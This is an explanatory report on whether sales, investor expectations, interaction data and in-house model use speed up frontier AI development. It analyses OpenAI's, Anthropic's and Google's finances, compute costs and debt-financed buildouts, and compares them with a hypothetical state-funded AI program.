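# Revenue and deployment feedback loops as a driver of commercial AI speed

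## The claim that customers make AI development faster

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are organisations whose large AI models are among the most capable of their day. They sell access to these models. Individuals pay by subscription, and businesses that connect the models to their own software pay by usage. Many in the industry believe that customers make the next model arrive sooner through a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes its own input. The industry often calls this loop a flywheel.

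In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described the cycle as starting with compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centers) that developers use to build and run models. In her account, more compute allows better research, which yields stronger models and better products. More people adopt those products, which brings in money, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), OpenAI adds that adoption provides feedback from real use and a view of future demand that helps the company decide how much to invest.

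The strongest form of the claim is that if two developers have equally good researchers and the same number of chips, but only one sells its models, the seller will reach each later level of capability first, and its lead will grow. On this account, each generation of models brings the seller revenue, usage data and investor confidence, which it uses to develop the next generation.

Whether customers make AI development faster matters to governments, because a government could fund and direct its own frontier model program, with no paying customers. Such a state program might fall behind commercial developers, because its budget would depend on legislators instead of sales, it would have few ordinary users, and no investors would fund it in expectation of next year's revenue. Or it might pull ahead, because it could skip productization, the work of turning a model into something people can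 buy. That work is extensive. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) lists a developer platform, consumer and business products, and devices among OpenAI's activities, alongside data centers, chips and models. A program meant only to build the most capable model could drop the platform, products and devices, and move their engineers and chips to research. Friar would reply that products generate demand and learning that improve the rest of the system, so dropping them would do more harm than good.

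### Building a model and serving it

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), explains that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* uses the wider term post-training for the work that follows pretraining, including reasoning training, which gets a model to think for longer before it answers.

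The final training run is the large computation that produces the model a developer releases. Before it, the developer runs many smaller experiments to try out methods and uses a good deal of computing to generate training data. Research compute covers the experiments, the data generation and the final training run.

Once the model is finished, the developer runs it to answer customers' requests, which is called serving or external inference. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. After a price cut in July 2026, OpenAI charged $0.20 per million tokens sent to its low-priced model GPT-5.6 Luna and $1.20 per million tokens the model returned. Each answer occupies chips for a short time, during which they aren't running experiments.

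A developer's total compute is therefore a poor guide to its research compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which estimates the capacity of five leading developers, counts research, training and inference together. If a company has total compute *C* and uses a share *s* of it to serve customers, it has (1 − *s*)*C* left for research. A state program that serves nobody needs only that much compute in total to match the company's research compute. For illustration, if serving took half of the company's chips, the program would need half as many chips as the company. People who expect the state program to pull ahead assume that *s* is large. Those who expect it to fall behind assume that sales make *C* grow so fast that the saving soon stops mattering, or that customers supply something that more chips cannot replace.

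The formula is slightly too favorable to the state program because it treats all chips as alike. Friar writes that OpenAI trains frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure. In August 2026 the company published the first performance results for Jalapeño, a chip it designed for inference. If a developer stopped serving customers, some of the hardware it freed would be poorly suited to training.

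### The inputs to progress

Four inputs determine how fast models improve: compute, methods, data and skilled people. Money pays directly for compute and staff. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) describes frontier companies as continually improving their technology by scaling up both, and by September 2025 these companies had grown from small startups into organisations with thousands of full-time staff. Data includes pretraining text, the problems that models practise on in reinforcement learning, and records of what users ask, accept, reject, correct and rate. Only organisations with users have much of this interaction data.

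It is harder to tell how much improvements in method depend on customers. There has been a great deal of algorithmic progress, meaning methods that yield more capability from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study of how model capabilities have changed over time, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer would keep improving its models even without more chips, which weakens the case that growing revenue is necessary.

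But developing new methods also takes computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computation went into developing each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. So developers have to pay for chips to develop some of these methods. Once a developer publishes a method, however, anyone can use it, including a state program.

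### Measuring speed

In comparisons of companies with a state program, speed means how quickly the best models become more capable. It does not include growth in users or revenue, or the number of products a company releases in a year.

One current measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. A single benchmark, or standard test, stops being informative once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that have taken several of them, and models score higher by doing better on the harder ones. Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains that the units are arbitrary. The scale fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI refits the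 whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move older scores by a few points.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Fourteen points is about 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that month that Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend.

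The index is an incomplete measure of capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two leaders, met the organisation's standard for an employee. A single score also hides differences between skills. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the general index, it had set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. This matters for any comparison with a state program, because customers may pull a company towards the skills they will pay for, and a government might want different ones.

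### How OpenAI came to need customers

OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that would rely on donations. Backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by its nonprofit, that could raise money from investors and pay them a limited return. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI said it expected to spend billions of dollars in the coming years on large-scale cloud computing, attracting and keeping talented people, and building AI supercomputers, and that it wanted to raise this money while still serving its mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI's first commercial product, paid access to the language model GPT-3, followed in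 2020.

OpenAI reached the mass market later, after releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Friar calls the release a research preview, meant to show what would happen if the public could use a frontier model directly. Adoption exceeded every prediction. By January 2026 the company was selling several subscription tiers and usage-based access for businesses, and it supported a free tier through advertising and commerce. By July it reported more than a billion active users.

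The order of events counts against the simplest version of the flywheel. Investment came first, then much stronger models, and only then large sales. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT subscriptions cannot have paid for that training. Sales did not start the progress, though they may have affected its pace later.

### Four loops

The word "flywheel" covers at least four separate loops, and a state program would stand differently towards each of them.

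- **Sales:** customers' payments go towards the compute and staff behind the next model.
- **Investors' expectations:** present growth persuades investors and lenders to pay for far more than present earnings could, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the largest developers' infrastructure plans at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits.
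- **Interaction data:** the way people use a product shows the developer where its models fail, and some of those records can help to train or test the next one.
- **In-house use:** the developer puts its own models to work on its own research and engineering, as when GPT-5.6 Sol helped to rewrite the software that serves OpenAI's models and cut the cost of serving by 20 percent.

The last of these loops can run without customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that have begun to automate more of their own development. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. A government laboratory with a good enough model could do the same. It could not easily copy the sales loop or the investor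 loop, though a public budget might replace the money from both.

### Sales and progress rising together

The best-known evidence for the flywheel is that OpenAI's compute and revenue grew together. Friar reports that the company's compute, measured by the electrical power it draws, went from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, its run rate (recent revenue, usually one month's, multiplied up to a full year) went from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. These are the company's own unaudited figures. The run rate was roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in each of the three years.

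Such a fit cannot show which curve drives the other. Friar thinks compute limited sales and that OpenAI would have won customers faster with more chips. That is plausible, but it only explains how compute raises revenue. The flywheel also needs revenue to fund more compute, and the evidence for that is weaker. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's annualized revenue for August at $13 billion, while press reports put its cloud computing bill for the year above $15 billion. Sales at that rate could not have covered the compute, let alone salaries, and investors made up the difference. Neither of Friar's curves measures capability, and her compute figures include the chips that serve customers.

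A third factor could also have driven both revenue and capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's revenue run rate tripled between 2023 and 2024 and slightly more than tripled the next year, so its growth rate hardly changed while the pace of capability progress nearly doubled. That looks more like the effect of a new method than of rising revenue, in which case better models attracted the customers.

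Defenders of the flywheel can respond that revenue and investment paid for the experiments that produced reasoning models. Barnett's finding that significant innovations need ever more compute partly supports this. Settling the question would require comparing the developers' funding with what they would have had without customers, which depends on who else would have paid. Microsoft, for example, put its first billion dollars into OpenAI before the company had a commercial product.

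## From sales to research budgets

Nobody can observe what OpenAI or Anthropic would have spent on research if they had had no customers. What customers did pay for is easier to find out, because most of the answer is in a company's income statement, its account of what it earned and spent over a period. Revenue comes in at the top. The company subtracts the direct cost of delivering the product, which for an AI developer is mainly serving, and the remainder is gross profit. Sales staff, marketing and administration take a further part. Only what is left can go to research, and if research costs more than that, investors and lenders supply the difference. In one line:

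*research spending = revenue − serving costs − other costs + outside capital used*

The outside capital used includes money the company raised in earlier years and is spending now. It is negative when sales more than cover the research.

The outside capital a developer uses roughly equals its running costs, including research, minus its revenue. Accountants call this difference the operating loss. A developer with an operating profit is therefore paying for its research out of sales. An outsider can establish this without knowing how much the developer spends on research or how it splits its chips between research and customers. The measure is approximate because income statements count some costs that use no cash, such as shares given to staff, and spread the price of equipment over several years. It therefore helps to check the result against cash flow.

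### OpenAI's accounts

Press reports put OpenAI's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $5.7 billion, its cost of revenue at $3.5 billion and its research spending at $8.6 billion. Gross profit was therefore $2.2 billion, or 39 percent of revenue. If all of it had gone to research, it would have covered about 26 percent of research spending.

The true share was lower because sales and administration also had to come out of that $2.2 billion. The identity implies that OpenAI used $6.4 billion of outside capital plus enough to cover its other costs, or at least half a billion dollars a week. At the same gross margin (gross profit as a share of revenue), it would have needed about $22 billion of revenue in the quarter to cover research alone, nearly four times its actual revenue.

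The year before looks similar. The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Revenue covered 38% of costs. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's compute and was one of its largest investors.

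### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's figures are more detailed because the company applied to sell shares on the stock market. It published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic*, citing the filing, reports revenue of $4.585 billion in 2025 and $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026. US rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but the 2026 figures are unaudited, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

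Accounts written before the November amendment give different figures. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, cites media reports of $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue, while the amended filing gives $16.956 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast an operating profit of $1 billion for the same quarter (许, *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*), but Anthropic made an operating loss.

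The table follows the filing as Sacra, Rijo and Franzen (2026) report it in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. The compute and operating figures for the first quarter of 2026 are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Period | Revenue ($bn) | Compute and infrastructure ($bn) | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.16 | 2.33 | 0.50 | −2.14 |
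| First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.40 | −1.67 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 2.08 | +0.97 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 | −0.57 |

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. By the shortcut above, revenue from customers that quarter covered the cost of serving, the sales force, administration and all of the research.

Headlines gave a very different impression because Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that about $72.4 billion of that came from notes that investors can convert into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company. No cash leaves the company, so this part of the loss doesn't affect the research budget.

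Cash flow supports the more favorable reading. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, while the company spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets. Part of the inflow came from timing, because some customers paid early and Anthropic paid some suppliers late. Anthropic also saves cash by paying its staff partly in shares, so existing shareholders in effect bear some of the cost of research.

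### Revenue per dollar of compute

In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this spending includes the cost of training new models as well as serving, so the ratio is not a gross margin. It depends on both how profitably the company serves customers and how much it chooses to spend on research. If a developer doubled its research compute, the ratio would fall, although its models might improve faster.

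Most of the rise came from sales. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue grew by 1,368 percent and compute spending by 300 percent. 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* summarises a discussion in which SemiAnalysis's staff attributed the gain to better hardware, more efficient systems and more capable models. They estimated that annual revenue per megawatt of serving capacity had risen from about $16 million to more than $60 million in a year.

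In the third quarter the ratio dropped to 1.72. Revenue grew by 47 percent over the previous quarter, but compute spending grew by about 78 percent. Anthropic says that $5.0 billion of its compute, roughly half of the quarter's total, came under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts for comparable capacity.

To keep the ratio at 2.08, Anthropic would have had to spend $1.7 billion less on compute. The premium for short-term capacity accounts for the whole fall if that capacity cost 50% more than long-term capacity. A premium of that size is plausible. According to 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, Elon Musk leased capacity at the Colossus data center to Anthropic at three to four times the market rate and could take it back with 90 days' notice. How much of the $5.0 billion went to that lease is unknown.

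Lower prices played a smaller part. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Adding that back would raise the ratio only to 1.78.

The return to an operating loss was also due to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges from Anthropic's matching of employee donations to charity. Without these charges, the company would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its operations brought in $2.7 billion of cash over the three months, according to Sacra's figures. Sales therefore still paid for research in the third quarter, though with a thinner margin because Anthropic was paying extra to have chips immediately. The accounts do not show whether those chips were used mainly for customers or for experiments.

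### Why a dollar of sales buys different amounts of research

The two companies also differ in gross margin. OpenAI made 39 cents of gross profit on each dollar of revenue in early 2026. In October, SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's gross margin on serving at 85 percent, and at close to 90 percent on additional sales. The comparison is loose because the Anthropic figures are an analyst's estimates for serving alone, while OpenAI's is a reported figure for the whole company. If it is roughly right, a dollar of new revenue supplies about twice as much research money at Anthropic as at OpenAI. At an 85 percent margin, OpenAI would have needed about $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to cover its $8.6 billion of research, instead of the $22 billion needed at 39 percent.

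The way the companies charge explains much of the gap. Usage-based sales, where customers pay more as they use more, made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. OpenAI still got over 65 percent of its revenue from subscriptions in the first quarter, according to SemiAnalysis, and heavier use by subscribers raises its costs without raising what they pay. SemiAnalysis calculated that a $200 monthly subscription could buy usage worth $8,000 to $12,000 at usage-based prices, and that the developer loses money once subscribers use an average of 5 to 10 percent of their allowance. OpenAI also serves a very large number of free users.

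Bookkeeping exaggerates the difference somewhat. Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell Anthropic's models through their cloud services and keep a share of the price. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the resellers' share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. These sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so the effect could be considerable.

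Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in that half-year, which sets an upper limit on the resellers' share. If all of it had gone to resellers, revenue after their share would have been $13.1 billion, and revenue per dollar of compute would have been $1.47 instead of $1.82. The operating result would not change, because revenue and costs would fall by the same amount. This is another reason to use operating profit to judge who pays for research.

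### Can each model repay its own cost?

Developers that lose money sometimes argue that their business is healthier than it looks in their annual accounts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a simplified example in a 2025 interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Suppose a company trains a model in 2023 for $100 million, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company trains a second model for $1 billion, which earns $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on a third. Each of the first two models earns twice what it cost to train. Yet the company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025, because each year it spends more on training the next model than it earns from the previous one.

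Suppose a model costs *R* to develop and earns a profit of *P* over its whole life, before research costs. It repays its own development cost if *P* is at least *R*. If development costs grow by a factor of *g* from one model to the next, sales can pay for the next model only if *P* is at least *gR*. In Amodei's example, *P* is 2*R* and *g* is 10, so each model repays its cost but the company still needs outside capital to develop the next one. Sales would cover the next model if *g* fell to 2, or if *g* stayed at 10 and *P* rose to 10*R*.

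The distinction matters a good deal for a state program. If models pass the first test but fail the second, customers are paying back the cost of past research, and someone else is funding the increase in scale meant to improve the next model.

Whether real models pass even the first test depends on how long they sell well, which is only until a rival or their own developer releases a better one. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) estimated that OpenAI made about $6 billion in revenue and $3 billion in gross profit from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its leading model. The company had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. On these estimates, the gross profit covered about 60 percent of that spending, before any sales or administrative costs. At about $750 million a month, it would have taken nearly seven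 months to cover all of it, but GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four.

Defenders reasonably reply that much of what OpenAI learned while developing GPT-5 went into its successors, so charging all of the research to GPT-5 makes it look worse than it was. Amodei's example can lead to the opposite error of counting only the final training run and leaving out the experiments behind it, including the failed ones. Over a long enough period, how the research is divided among models makes no difference to the total, since all of it must be counted somewhere. OpenAI as a whole had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025.

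Anthropic's models are also replaced quickly. According to Lorica, models released in the six months before September 2026 produced more than 80 percent of the company's third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) gives nearly the same figure. SemiAnalysis's staff thought the rest reflected the time large companies take to upgrade. Even so, in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's profit from the models it was selling exceeded its spending on their successors.

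Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic could not spend more. It says that it has at times sought more computing capacity than cloud providers were willing to supply. If chips were scarce in the spring, *g* was low for a reason outside the company's control, and part of the profit was money Anthropic would have spent on research if it could have obtained the compute. The expensive short-term compute of the following quarter is consistent with this explanation.

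The short lives of models also make research hard to cut. A developer that stopped building new models could save money for a few months, but most of its revenue would soon be at risk, as Lorica argues. Customers who pay by usage can leave without waiting for a contract to end, and much of Anthropic's revenue comes without a long-term commitment. Sales therefore pay for some of a company's research and also pressure it to do that research quickly. A government laboratory would not face that pressure from customers, though rivalry with other countries could replace it.

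### Google's older products

Google DeepMind has never had to fund itself from sales of its own models. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising. Alphabet's operating profit that year was about $129 billion after research spending, so its older businesses had already paid for the AI research. For DeepMind, the identity must also include a term for money transferred from other products.

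Such transfers funded DeepMind for years before it had much to sell. Its British accounts for 2019 show that it lost £477 million and that another company in the group cancelled £1.1 billion of its debt. Alphabet now sells access to its Gemini models, but it combines their development costs with various corporate expenses in its financial reports, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the research Gemini's customers pay for. Meta similarly pays for its models with advertising revenue.

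This arrangement resembles a state program more than the funding of OpenAI or Anthropic does. A funder with a large income from other sources decides how much to spend on AI, and the models do not have to earn anything first. Google's record suggests that a laboratory can stay at or near the frontier with this kind of funding.

Google's case also shows the limits of a rich parent company's help. By mid-2026 Alphabet had raised $84.75 billion by selling shares, so even its advertising income did not cover all its capital needs. In a discussion after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, SemiAnalysis's analysts argued that Google was short of chips for its own use because it had leased many of them to others on long contracts and had no right to take them back. They blamed the shortage for the departure of leading researchers.

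Anthropic, one of the biggest customers for Google's chips, has committed to pay Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion. Some of what Anthropic's customers spend will therefore go to Alphabet, which can use it to help fund models that compete with Anthropic's.

### When sales began to pay

Among these companies, Anthropic is the only independent developer whose sales have covered its research, and they have done so only since the second quarter of 2026. Before then it relied on investors, but used less of their money than its size might suggest. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz (2026) remarked in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had spent very little money. Allowing for the cash that came in during the first half of 2026, Anthropic had used roughly $13 billion of outside capital by the end of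 2025. OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 alone was one and a half times that amount, and in the first quarter of 2026 its sales still covered at most a quarter of its research. Google's customers, most of them advertisers, have paid for its AI research since long before ChatGPT.

These dates fit poorly with the idea that sales of AI models determine how fast AI advances. Epoch AI's index began to rise faster in April 2024, two years before any independent developer's sales covered its research costs. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in about as much revenue every two days as it had in all of 2024.

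Even at Anthropic, revenue can pay for research without being what makes it possible. The company's total operating costs in the second quarter of 2026 were $10.6 billion, and the reserve it held at the end of June could have covered three years of spending at that rate without any revenue. Investors and lenders had supplied $110.8 billion in the first half of the year, while revenue was more than doubling from one quarter to the next.

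## Raising money on expected sales

Investors who buy a developer's shares are buying a claim on profits it has yet to make. To decide what to pay, they estimate the profit in each future year and discount it, because a dollar in ten years' time is worth less to them than a dollar now:

*V* = *P*₁/(1 + *r*) + *P*₂/(1 + *r*)² + *P*₃/(1 + *r*)³ + …

*V* is the company's value. *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the profits investors expect in year 1, year 2 and later, averaged over good and bad outcomes. *r* is the yearly return they want for waiting and taking the risk.

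Suppose a developer will earn nothing for four years and then, if its models succeed, $100 billion a year indefinitely. With *r* at 10 percent, the company would be worth $683 billion today if success were certain. Investors who think the chance of success is 50 percent would value it at about $340 billion. If the company then releases a product that sells well, and investors raise their estimate to 80 percent, its value rises to about $546 billion, although it has still not made a profit. To raise $30 billion by issuing new shares, the owners would give up 8 percent of the company before the release and 5 percent after it.

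Sales give investors evidence that a laboratory demonstration cannot. They show that people want the model, and prices show whether customers will pay more than it costs to run. Sales growth also gives investors a basis for forecasting revenue in later years. Start-ups with no product have also raised money, but sales increase the amount a company can raise.

Before Anthropic went public, investors valued it at $965 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts that at 20.5 times the company's stated run rate of $47 billion. At that multiple, each additional $1 billion of yearly sales added $20.5 billion to Anthropic's value. By issuing new shares worth a twentieth of that gain, the company could raise as much as the added sales would bring in over a year, without having to spend any of that money on serving customers.

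A multiple that high assumes years of further growth. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at gross margins of 40 to 50 percent, to justify a valuation of $965 billion. Its annualized revenue was about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so revenue would have to grow five- to sevenfold in roughly four years. If growth slows, investors lower both their sales forecast and the multiple, so the company's value falls faster than its sales.

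### Who bears the loss

When a developer sells new shares, the investors bear the loss if sales fall short of expectations, because the company never has to repay them. OpenAI secured $122 billion in commitments this way in its March 2026 funding round, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

With convertible notes, the lender takes shares if the company does well. If it does badly, the lender can remain a creditor, who is repaid before shareholders and loses only what the company cannot pay. These notes are hard to value. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Amazon's accounts with Anthropic's and found that their values for the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

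Amazon is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers. Suppliers have an extra reason to fund a developer, because it will spend much of the money on their chips and data centers. They also attach conditions to limit their losses. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depends partly on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes. But if weak sales left Anthropic needing the money, some of it would not arrive.

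Broadcom, which supplies Google-designed chips to Anthropic, agreed in March 2026 to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of cash rent for equipment. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement, and each quarter Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it. At 9 percent, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years. Anthropic gets the chips years before it pays for them, and Broadcom bears the loss if Anthropic never pays.

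A compute commitment, a contract to pay for future capacity, works similarly, but the developer takes out no loan. The cloud company spends its own or borrowed money on buildings and chips because the developer has promised to rent them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum payments to three cloud companies at $276.2 billion, owed even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. Google's share is the largest, followed by Amazon's at $110 billion and Microsoft's at $44.9 billion. If sales disappoint, Anthropic's shareholders lose first, because the company must still pay for chips that earn nothing. If Anthropic runs out of money, the cloud companies are left with the chips.

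### How Anthropic financed a $50 billion buildout

Epoch AI's August 2026 case study shows how much money lenders will commit based on sales that a developer has not yet made. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, it announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, about 5.5 times that revenue. Lenders arranged much of the debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May.

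A company created to finance the chips raised $34.5 billion from investors led by funds run by the asset manager Apollo, so Anthropic did not borrow this money itself. The company uses the money to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, and the chips are collateral that the lenders can have sold if the rent stops. The investors provide the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion expected by summer 2027.

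The debt has three parts, called tranches, which carry different risks.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Protection if Anthropic stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0bn | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Repaid before B; Broadcom covers shortfalls |
| A2 | $24.0bn | 5.75% | Repaid before B; Broadcom covers shortfalls |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | None beyond what remains after A1 and A2 |

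If Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding and the chips sold for half that, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive the $17.25 billion from the sale. Broadcom would pay them the other $12.75 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would lose everything. Broadcom's reported maximum exposure is $29 billion.

Broadcom's promise makes the debt cheaper. The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders do, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Part of that saving comes from the A2 lenders being repaid first, so Broadcom's backing is worth at most $660 million a year on this tranche.

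Five project companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centers for the chips. Each will rent its data center to Fluidstack, a computing provider that will supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf has also promised to finish the buildings, so it bears the cost of construction problems. Despite these promises, the $3.2 billion of debt there carries 7.75 percent interest, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that lenders see real risks.

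Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. A company with under $9 billion in yearly sales got its infrastructure without having the cash to buy it. The largest developers' sales have since grown, so they should be able to support larger debts, and each loan that performs well should make the next one easier to arrange. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone, another asset manager, describe the chip loan as the first in a program for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

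The case is weaker evidence that lenders will rely on a developer's future sales alone. Only 13 percent of the chip debt lacked Broadcom's backing. For the rest, lenders relied partly on the finances of an older company with many other customers. Repeating the arrangement for 20 gigawatts at a similar cost per gigawatt would take nearly $700 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to back about $600 billion of it to keep the same proportion. Epoch AI expects a record of repayments to reassure lenders, and the program will depend on that because Broadcom is unlikely to be able to guarantee so much debt.

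### Counting Anthropic's commitments

The $50 billion plan is a small part of what Anthropic has since agreed to pay for. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble for capacity after unexpected demand for Claude Code, its coding agent, and Cowork, a similar tool for office work. Other totals published within weeks of each other range from about $540 billion to more than $800 billion, mainly because they include different contracts.

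Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took two figures from the October prospectus: $417 billion of contracts with providers, and $125 billion to $150 billion of further capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. They total $542 billion to $567 billion. The total excludes $125.2 billion of rent for Anthropic Direct, a plan under which partners will build and manage data centers for the company.

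Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, instead counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. The $750 billion equals the $475 billion plus the Anthropic Direct rent and the top estimate for the later capacity, so Kahn probably added those figures. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

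The amended prospectuses include a fuller table of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. The obligations totalled $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Sean notes that the 2 November table omits the later Google capacity, which would take the total above $1 trillion.

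All these figures overstate what Anthropic is obliged to pay, because it can end some of the contracts early. For example, its lease of Colossus from Elon Musk's SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and inter.capital counts it at up to $45 billion. But either company can end the lease with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes, so Anthropic is committed to less than $4 billion at any time. Later deals raised the possible total with SpaceX to $120.5 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $671.5 billion of signed Anthropic contracts and marks $441.7 billion of that as non-cancelable, though Anthropic can leave some of those contracts if the supplier breaches them.

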